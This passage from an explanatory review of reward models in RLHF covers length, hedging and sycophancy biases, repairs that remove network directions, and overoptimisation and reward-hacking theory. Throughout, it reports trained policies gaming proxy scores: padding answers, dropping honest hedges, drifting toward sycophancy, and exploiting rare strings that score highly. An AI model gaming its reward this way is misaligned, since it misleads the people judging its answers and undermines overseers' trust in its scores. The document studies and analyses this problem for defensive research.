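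The order of the answer options in the prompt also affected accuracy. DeBERTa was more accurate when the correct option came last, while the other four models were more accurate when it came first.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model had got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then scored the suggested answer above the correct one between 24% and 63% of the time.

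The researchers also tested whether rewards depend on how closely an answer matches the style of a particular language model. For each of 4,800 answers, they measured how much more probable the text was under one language model than under a panel of others, then checked whether the reward rose with that difference. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This is weaker evidence of bias than the length test because the researchers did not hold answer quality fixed, and some styles may go with better answers.

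No people judged the answers in these tests, so the tests show where scores differ from correctness but not always whether human judgement differs in the same way. The penalty for hedging may well come from human raters, who also mark down uncertainty. The newer models' penalty for length probably doesn't, since people tend to prefer longer answers.

### Removing a direction from the network

Fein and colleagues also proposed a repair that needs no retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its final layer computes the score from them. To find how the network represents hedging, the researchers feed it hedged and plain versions of the same answers. They subtract the average activations of the plain versions from those of the hedged ones and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p. For a new answer with activations h,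 they compute

h′ = h − (p · h) p

and pass h′ to the final layer. The product p · h measures how far the answer lies along the hedging direction, and the subtraction sets that distance to zero. If the final layer is a weighted sum with weights w, the repair lowers the score by (p · h)(w · p), which is exactly what the direction had contributed. For example, suppose a hedged answer lies three units along the direction, the plain version lies one unit along it, and each unit costs half a point. The hedge costs one point before the repair and nothing afterwards.

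The repair almost eliminated the penalty for hedging, leaving between −3.6 and 1.8 points depending on the model. With long correct solutions, the Allen model's success rate rose from 56.2% to 75.5% and the larger Skywork Qwen model's rose from 71.0% to 81.4%. The Skywork Llama model barely improved. DeBERTa's success rate fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which reflects its inability to judge the mathematics. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the repairs and at least 69.3% after each of them, so the repairs barely harmed the models' general ability to rank answers.

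The effect of answer position was harder to correct. On multiple-choice mathematics, the repair cut the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but left the Skywork Llama model's at about 7.6.

The method works when one direction carries most of the unwanted feature and little else of value. To check this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise each feature from the activations. It separated long answers from short ones almost perfectly in four of the five reward models. After they removed a single direction, a new classifier did little better than chance in most models, though the smallest Skywork model still contained a lot of information about length.

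Sycophancy is different because agreeing with a user is a mistake only when the user is wrong. The classifier was poor at distinguishing agreement with correct claims from agreement with incorrect ones, which suggests that the two share a direction. Removing that direction therefore also removes agreement with correct claims. When a user supplied the right answer to a mathematics question that the Allen model had got wrong, the model accepted it 96.3% of the time before the repair and 27.6% afterwards. It also accepted wrong suggestions more often, with the rate rising from 75.6% to 88.7%.

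Fein and colleagues put model style in the same category, arguing that it is mixed up with content and has several sources that vary with the prompt. Their evidence for this is less clear. The classifier could only partly separate styles at first, which suggests that no single direction captures them well, but removing one direction still reduced its accuracy to near chance in most models.

### When a repair moves the problem elsewhere

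Even after one bias is successfully corrected, training still pushes the policy to score highly. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy can then shift to another feature that the reward model overrates, which they call reward bias substitution. Such shifts are more likely because features are often correlated. For example, eight language models wrote 14,375 replies to people describing a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged them at fault. Replies that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, so a penalty on length could favour endorsement.

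They tested the idea by training a 3-billion-parameter language model to score highly on the Skywork Llama reward model. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer, and ran the training four times at each of three values of λ.

| Measure after training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
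|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident while getting more trivia questions wrong. RLHF without the penalty did not change trivia accuracy, so RLHF alone did not cause the drop. Sycophancy did not change significantly. The proposed explanation is that hedges take up tokens and the reward model already gives them lower scores, so the penalty further reinforced dropping them.

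The loss of accuracy is clearer than its cause. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, and Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the policy's scores had come to depend more on confidence, so the penalty may have damaged accuracy in some other way. The experiment also used only one reward model, one policy and one set of training prompts, and the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the highest penalty is 29% to 52%.

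Most researchers check a repair by running the repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers, but a trained policy produces different ones. In their second argument, Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set can always distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias or does harm, even if the test includes the true value of every answer. They constructed four starting policies with the same reward model, repair and test results. Training improved the true objective in two cases, though another bias also changed in one of them, and made it worse in the other two.

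Pooling answers to different prompts can make a correction for length bias look more effective than it is for best-of-N, which only compares answers to the same prompt. One published correction estimates how reward varies with length across all answers and subtracts that trend. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 in pooled answers, but raised it slightly within prompts, from 0.10 to 0.12. With the Allen model, it lowered the accuracy of the selected mathematics solutions from 71.5% to 67.9%. The direction-removal method did better within prompts, bringing the correlation closer to zero for all five models on general requests. But when an LLM judge compared the answers selected by the corrected and original models, controlling for length, it preferred the corrected model's choices for only four of the five.

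Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such repairs and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. Two other methods from 2026, which the survey does not cover, reportedly reduce several biases at once.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns separate edits to a reward model's final layer for features such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each new dataset, it selects the edits that seem to matter most, without knowing which answers people preferred. On a test built from arena votes for the less heavily styled answer, the average accuracy of five reward models rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. The low starting accuracy doesn't by itself prove that the models exaggerate style, because the test includes only votes that went against the more styled answer. If most voters prefer that answer, a model that predicted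 the majority perfectly would still get these votes wrong.

Raising accuracy on this kind of test can also lower it on other pairs. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) applied the trend-subtraction method to a reward model called FsfairX in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. Its accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% where the better answer was plainer, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% where the better answer was more stylish, and overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by limiting how much each edit could reduce accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

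They also trained two policies against an edited reward model, which is much closer to the check that Lamparth and colleagues recommend. An LLM judge rated the answers on quality, unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy. Both policies were less verbose and less sycophantic than when trained on the original reward model. Quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of ten in one policy and barely changed in the other. This is good evidence that reducing verbosity or sycophancy didn't simply increase the other. However, the main results don't cover stated confidence or factual accuracy, the two measures that worsened under the length penalty, or whether the policies became less willing to agree with users who were right.

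Shinoda and colleagues found individual units in the network whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and fixed those units at their median values. This changed less than 2% of the units and avoided the trade-off between plain and stylish answers, but it changed the scores very little. On pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0%, while a simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%.

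Policies trained on preferences from the repaired reward models usually did better on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers with those of a reference model. After adjusting for length, the win rate of one Llama policy rose from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX and from 37.5% to 41.9% with another reward model. But its answers were about as long as before, so the repair had removed little of the pressure towards length. The results are therefore encouraging, but they are a weak test of whether reducing one bias shifts the pressure to another.

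### When length or confidence is quality

These methods may remove some things worth keeping. A longer answer can be better because it explains more, as can a confident one whose author has good reason to be sure. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which two ways of suppressing length more than doubled reward models' failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Other work in their survey found that scores rose with length when the extra words carried information. So some of the correlation between length and reward reflects content that people want.

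A reward model may also use length as a clue when it cannot check an answer. Suppose 70% of the long answers in its training data are correct, but only 50% of the short ones. A reward model that can't do the mathematics will predict better if it scores long answers higher. This works until a policy learns to pad its answers, because padding makes an answer longer without making it more likely to be correct.

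A study can separate the effects of length and correctness by writing each answer in four versions: correct and short, correct and long, incorrect and short, incorrect and long. The difference in score between the two correct versions shows how much the reward model values length. The difference between a correct and an incorrect version of the same length shows how much it values correctness. The GSM8K test left out the long incorrect version. It showed that length sometimes outweighs correctness in the newer models' scores, but it could not show whether padding affects the scores of correct and incorrect solutions equally.

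Confidence needs a slightly different test because its value depends on whether the answer is correct. Fein and colleagues proposed that a reward model able to judge a question should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged incorrect one and a plain incorrect one. In a related test, they added a low, medium or high confidence label to answers and checked whether reward models favoured higher confidence on the questions the models could answer correctly.

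Removing the confidence directions entirely raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork Qwen model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model. The Llama model's preferred confidence already tracked correctness more closely, and removing the directions discarded useful information. Removing only half of the component along each direction left the Llama model's correlation almost unchanged.

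These designs are easiest to apply when an answer key settles what is correct. Even then, correctness is only part of quality, since a student may learn more from a 477-word solution than from a 171-word one. For open-ended requests, researchers can change one feature of an answer, such as by padding it, while keeping its facts the same, and then give both versions to people and to the reward model. If the model scores the padded version higher and people with time to read carefully also choose it, the model has predicted their preference correctly, and they may have a good reason for it. If those readers have no preference, the difference in scores comes from the model.

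## What happens when a model is trained hard against the score?

When a model is trained too long against a reward model, its scores keep rising but its answers stop improving. Developers stop training early to avoid this problem, which is called overoptimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their goal.

### Why a high score contains error

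The effect is easiest to see in best-of-N. Suppose that each answer's score is its true reward plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will on average score 2.50 points above the mean. Half of the variance in scores comes from error, so on average half of this lead is error, and the chosen answer's true reward is 1.25 above the mean. Errors average zero across all answers but 1.25 for the chosen one, because picking the highest score favors answers with large positive errors.

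*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for this case: the share of the lead that is real equals the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the variances of the true reward and the error. Because that share is always positive, stronger selection still finds better answers, though true reward rises less than the score. Independent errors of this kind therefore can't explain why true reward falls.

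Task success falls under harder selection only if bad answers are overrepresented among the highest scores, as with Karpathy's example of "the" repeated many times. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a worthless string that the reward model scores above everything else. Best-of-16 returns it 1.6% of the time, best-of-1,000 63% of the time and best-of-5,000 over 99% of the time. When N is small, the benefit of choosing among ordinary answers outweighs the occasional worthless string, but when N is large, the string is nearly always the answer returned. It would appear in only about 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs, so it would barely affect the accuracy measured by an ordinary test.

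Less extreme errors can also mislead training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a reward model that scores very good and very bad answers exactly but is noisy about middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. If the noise is large enough, the highest scores still go mostly to middling answers, because large overestimates are more common than very good answers.

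Gao and colleagues suggest that a reward model that uses length as a clue to quality may keep rewarding longer answers beyond the lengths in its training data, where extra words no longer help.

### How far selection and training move the policy

Best-of-N leaves the policy's parameters alone, but it changes how often each answer reaches the user, so it has a KL divergence too. The usual formula is

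KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Let u be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-N returns that answer N · u^(N−1) times as often as the policy alone would, because any of the N draws could produce it and the other N − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winning answers. The factor N contributes ln N. The average of ln u over the winning answers is −1/N, so the factor u^(N−1) contributes −(N − 1)/N, and the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

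For N = 16, ln N is 2.77 and 15/16 is 0.94, so the difference is about 1.84 nats. Best-of-1,000 comes to 5.9 nats and best-of-60,000 to 10.0. Once N is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is an upper bound. If a policy has only two possible answers, each equally likely, best-of-N can at most return the higher-scoring one every time, so the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes. The formula is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with most long answers. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats.

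Reinforcement learning can change a policy much more than best-of-16 sampling, which makes an answer at most 16 times as likely as before. The best policy under a KL penalty weights each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, if one answer scores ten points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 22,000. Training also proceeds in steps, each starting from the policy that the last one produced, so a strange answer that the original policy almost never wrote can become common if each step makes it, or something close to it, slightly more frequent.

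A reward model can do harm by scoring a bad answer too highly, even if that answer doesn't get the highest score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a bad answer that scores above the policy's current average but below the best answer. Training can move the policy towards the bad answer and then stall near it, which delays improvement.

### The experiment with a gold reward model

Measuring overoptimisation with people is expensive, because the effects are small and researchers need many judgements at each stage of training. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" model, treating its scores as the true objective. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels,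 keeping a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

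The constant a sets the initial gain, and b sets how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-N, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or roughly best-of-1,400. The gain is 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score at that peak and falls to zero by 25 nats. The curve for reinforcement learning bends down more gently, but it can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

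Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. This makes the curve more convincing than one fitted after seeing all the data, although it has no theoretical derivation.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b and reached higher peak gold scores. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold score and gained less. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This suggests that a more capable policy doesn't exploit the proxy sooner, but the experiment compared only two sizes.

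Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-N before producing the same gain or the same damage, so a limit in nats that suits one method doesn't carry over to the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold score. In effect, it only stopped training earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

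Their curve can also be used to estimate how much fresh comparisons help. Suppose a developer splits a run into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each. If a and b stay the same and the distances d add up, the final gold score rises by b · d · ln k. This fits the experience of Christiano and colleagues, who kept collecting comparisons during training. The gain comes entirely from reducing the curve's downward bend. New rounds don't recover the score lost to ordinary random error from the start, because a already includes that loss.

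Some newer methods train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse.

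### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model of the problem.

Their model has a large stock of possible answers, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. A dataset records which answer won in each of M pairs, and whoever chose the pairs knew neither the rewards nor the prompts to come. The starting policy picks a suitable answer without any knowledge of the rewards, so it earns μ on average. An informed policy can use the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the starting policy must not exceed K. Its average gain over μ then satisfies

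gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof establishes one limit from K and another from M. The limit from K uses a standard inequality: for any quantity f, its average under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t · (R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. Under the starting policy R is normally distributed, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

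gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) had already shown that such a square-root limit holds whenever extreme rewards are about as rare as in a normal distribution.

For the limit from M, note that M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, of which at most 2pM suit a given prompt on average. The data reveal nothing about any other answer, whose expected reward is still μ. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected lead of the best compared answer that suits the prompt. The largest of several values of e^{t(R−μ)} is never more than their sum, and the average of that sum is at most 2pM · e^{t²σ²/2}. Allowing for the possibility of no gain adds one to the count. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

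gain ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

and the best choice of t turns this into σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Neither argument depends on how a developer trains the reward model or whether the labels contain random errors.

Suppose one answer in 100 suits a given prompt (p = 0.01) and a developer has 300,000 comparisons (M = 300,000). Then 2pM is 6,000, and ln 6,001 is about 8.7. At 1.84 nats, the divergence of best-of-16, the ceiling is 1.92σ, close to the 1.77σ that a perfect scorer would gain by picking the best of 16 answers. The ceiling rises with K until 8.7 nats, roughly the divergence of best-of-16,000, and then stays at 4.2σ. With ten times as many comparisons, it would stop rising at 11.0 nats and reach only about 4.7σ.

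This ceiling levels off but never falls, so the theorem doesn't predict the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed. The fall must come from how a proxy uses its data. If a proxy gave every answer its expected true reward given the comparisons, the policy's average proxy score in this model would equal its average true reward, and optimising one would optimise the other.

Aouad and colleagues used such a proxy to show how much of the ceiling is achievable. They compared every pair within a small group of answers, so 300,000 comparisons cover a group of 774. At p = 0.01, about eight of these suit a given prompt, and the best of eight is only about 1.4σ above average, far below the 4.2σ ceiling. As the data grow, the guaranteed gain comes to within a factor of √2 of the ceiling.

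### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron family as the gold reward model. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A small language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the researchers paired these to make up to 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score reached at any N. They repeated the analysis after reweighting the sampled answers to match an ideal KL-penalised policy.

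Ten versions of the smallest proxy, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, gave these fits with best-of-N and error-free labels:

| Peak gold score grows in proportion to | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 99.2% |
| ln M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The formula fitted the larger proxies almost as well, explaining at least 97% of the variation when the labels had no errors. It explained about 95% to 96% when the researchers drew the labels at random using Bradley–Terry probabilities, which made 33.6% of them differ from the error-free labels.

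These results are strong evidence that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the square root. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, and over such a short range it is hard to distinguish from ln M. Statistical tests could not separate the two for the smallest proxy, though they favoured the square root for the larger proxies with error-free labels. Each fit also had two free constants, so the fits test the shape of the curve, not the height of the ceiling.

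The formula fitted even though the gold scores were not exactly normal and, on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. Choosing the best N also required gold scores, which a developer wouldn't have. The formula does suggest how to set the limit, since the useful KL divergence grows with ln(pM) and ten times the data justifies about 2.3 nats more. But p is a stylised quantity that nobody can determine directly from a dataset.

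### When optimising a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* when a proxy could be safe however hard it is optimised. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy can never reduce the true reward.

The paper illustrates the definition with a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never gives a higher score to a set of clean rooms that the owner values less. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

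The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, so it has only eight possible policies. A language model can give its answers in any proportions, which makes the condition much stricter. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and a proxy scores them 3, 1 and 0. The proxy ranks the answers correctly, but switching from always giving B to giving A half the time and C the other half raises the average proxy score from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the average true reward from 2 to 1.5.

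Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If policies can vary continuously in every direction, an unhackable proxy must rank all of them exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the rewards is constant. The same is true when only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy are considered. Less trivial unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the original proof needs an extra condition to exclude some degenerate cases.

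Almost no learned reward model could meet this standard, but failing it does not necessarily cause harm. In the example with three answers, full optimisation leads to always giving A, which is the right result. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, which counts reward hacking only when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. This is closer to what a developer would call a failure, and whether it happens depends on the kind of errors the proxy makes.

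Kwa and colleagues looked at how rare very large errors are. They call an error heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain an enormous proxy score with almost no increase in KL divergence.

For example, suppose that under the starting policy, answers whose score errors exceed t points have a probability of 1/t³. At t = 1,000, that is one answer in a billion. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. At t = 100,000, it needs to give them only once in 10,000 answers to gain as much, and the divergence drops to 0.0024 nats. The other answers are unchanged, so their quality has not improved. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, a gain of 10 points would require a divergence of about 10 nats at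 either value of t.

A KL penalty therefore can't rule out such policies when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues called this catastrophic Goodhart. They also showed a similar effect from keeping only answers that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward, the selected answers become no better than average as the threshold rises. But their main theorem proves only that bad policies exist, and they thought ordinary training probably wouldn't find them.

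Results are much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward also has no upper limit, it grows without limit as a developer relaxes the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts to find out which case applies in practice. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, scored too highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it could have missed worse cases.

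These findings seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who saw gold scores fall. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that errors are not independent of quality. The features that make a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer bad. In that case, light tails alone would not prevent overoptimisation.

When errors are heavy-tailed, one remedy is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalises making a rare answer common far more heavily. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order two is about 11.5 nats at t = 1,000 and 16 nats at t = 100,000, so the more extreme strategy gets a larger penalty, whereas under KL it gets a smaller one. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and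 with strings designed to fool the reward model, the Rényi penalty kept proxy and gold scores closer together than a KL penalty did.

Another approach is to optimise less. Sriraman and Block proved that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate when the reward model rarely misjudges pairs of typical answers. Too large an N still leads to reward hacking, but they describe a regularised version whose guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. Skalse and colleagues are more cautious and recommend using a learned reward only to produce a policy, then testing that policy separately before deploying it.

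### What a gold reward model leaves out

The main limitation of the experiments, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that a gold reward model, itself a learned score, takes the place of the human judge. The experiments can therefore measure how far a proxy departs from the judge it learned from, but not how far that judge departs from the true objective.

A gold reward model may also have the biases that Fein and colleagues found in other reward models. If it gives lower scores to honest expressions of doubt, a policy that stops expressing doubt would earn a higher gold score, which would count as a real improvement in the experiment. The proxies are the same kind of network as the gold model, and if they share its errors, the measured gap between proxy and gold scores will be smaller than the gap between proxy scores and human judgement.

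The experiments show that overoptimisation doesn't depend on human mistakes. Gao's gold model was perfectly consistent and, by definition, always right, yet policies still learned to exploit the proxies trained on its choices. This isolates Karpathy's second problem, accidental high scores. Reward models trained on human choices also learn from a limited sample, so human approval will probably rise and fall in a similar way. But there is no reason to expect the peak at the same number of nats, because people disagree with one another and change their minds. Aouad and colleagues left human preferences for future work. Wrong answers can also persuade people, an effect that a fixed gold score can't represent and only studies of human judges can measure.

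Checking answers against an answer key avoids the problem of a learned gold score. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a hand-made proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy score climbed steadily during training, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2% despite a small KL penalty.

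After training, only 10.9% of the model's responses contained a properly formatted yes or no, down from 90.0% before. The proxy rewarded more words than the 256-token limit allowed, so responses grew to fill the limit and many were cut off before the final line, where the answer belonged. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. The 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set just one of five answers was right, so it is unclear whether the model's legal reasoning suffered. The proxy in this example did not track task success at all, but it was unusually crude. Labellers would notice that a yes-or-no question had gone unanswered, and a reward model trained on their choices would probably have penalised the missing answer.

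## Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. Accuracy is a fairly good predictor of how a reward model will do in best-of-N, where it only has to choose among finished answers. It is a much weaker predictor of results in reinforcement learning, which also depend on how well the reward model suits the policy being trained.

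### How reward models are tested

The simplest way to measure a reward model's accuracy is to hold back some labelled pairs from training and count how often the model scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing gets 50%, and because people disagree with each other, even the best possible result is well below 100%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Excluding ties, the best dedicated reward model agreed with 66.6% of the votes.

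Researchers can compare reward models from different developers on shared test sets. An early one, *RewardBench* (2024), has a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt and covers chat, reasoning and safety. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, on which leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from chatbot users. Most prompts have four answers, only one of them right, so random guessing would score 25% on those.

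The method for deciding which answer is right varies by subject. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate. Small programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u, and the researchers verified every mathematics item by hand. In the Focus section, the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question. Since most of these labels record correctness rather than popularity, the score is better evidence about the true objective than about human judgement.

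One part uses prompts with more than one right answer. "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, training might push a policy to prefer "red" over "green" more strongly than it pushes the policy to avoid "brown".

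Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average that Malik and colleagues reported, 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on Focus but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Fein and colleagues still listed it as the leader in 2026, although it was among the models they found to be biased against length and hedging. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, averaged 79.5% but scored higher than Skywork on mathematics, 89.8% to 77.6%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses the test for LLM judges.

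*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models' scores reflect correctness rather than style. GPT-4o wrote most of the right and wrong answers, so a reward model could not succeed by favouring the answers of a stronger model. In one example, the right answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

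Each answer in RM-Bench comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of them, the right answer is more elaborate in three easy ones, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in three hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate on all three groups. The top model in 2024, an earlier Skywork model, scored 89.0% on the easy comparisons, 74.7% when the styles matched and 46.6% on the hard comparisons. It scored 28.4% on the hard mathematics comparisons. A model called SOLAR had the opposite tendency, scoring 57.5% on the easy comparisons and 69.4% on the hard ones.

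In 2026, the *BIASREDUCER* experiments of Liu and colleagues tested five reward models, none among the largest, on the hard comparisons. The models scored between 44.6% and 60.0%, and editing their final layers raised the average from 52.5% to 60.8%.

### How 98% accuracy can hide a serious flaw

Suppose 1% of answers are bad but the reward model scores them above all others, and it ranks every other pair correctly. It then misranks only the pairs with one bad and one ordinary answer, which make up 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of random pairs, so its accuracy is about 98%. But the chance that best-of-100 returns a bad answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with 1% for a single sampled answer.

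If about 1% of answers are bad, a reward model that always ranks them last but orders the rest at random has an accuracy of only 51%. Best-of-100 sampling with this model would almost never return a bad answer, but the answers it returned would be no better than the average ordinary one. Whether it is preferable to a more accurate model that sometimes picks bad answers depends on how much harm a bad answer does. Accuracy doesn't reflect that harm because it counts every misranked pair equally.

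Sriraman and Block proved a general limit on the harm that a reward model's errors can do. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, so misjudged pairs can become at most N times as common. The reward model's predicted win rate against the starting policy can therefore exceed the true win rate by at most N times the pairwise error. With a pairwise error of 1.98%, the limit for best-of-16 is about 32 percentage points. For best-of-100 the limit is uninformative, because it is above 100 points and two win rates can't differ by more than that.

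### Test scores and results after training

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 with their results in use. For best-of-N, they drew 16 answers to each question from a language model called Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer to each question. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of the answers it selected was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many answers right that the selection made little difference. The correlation may be lower with stronger language models.

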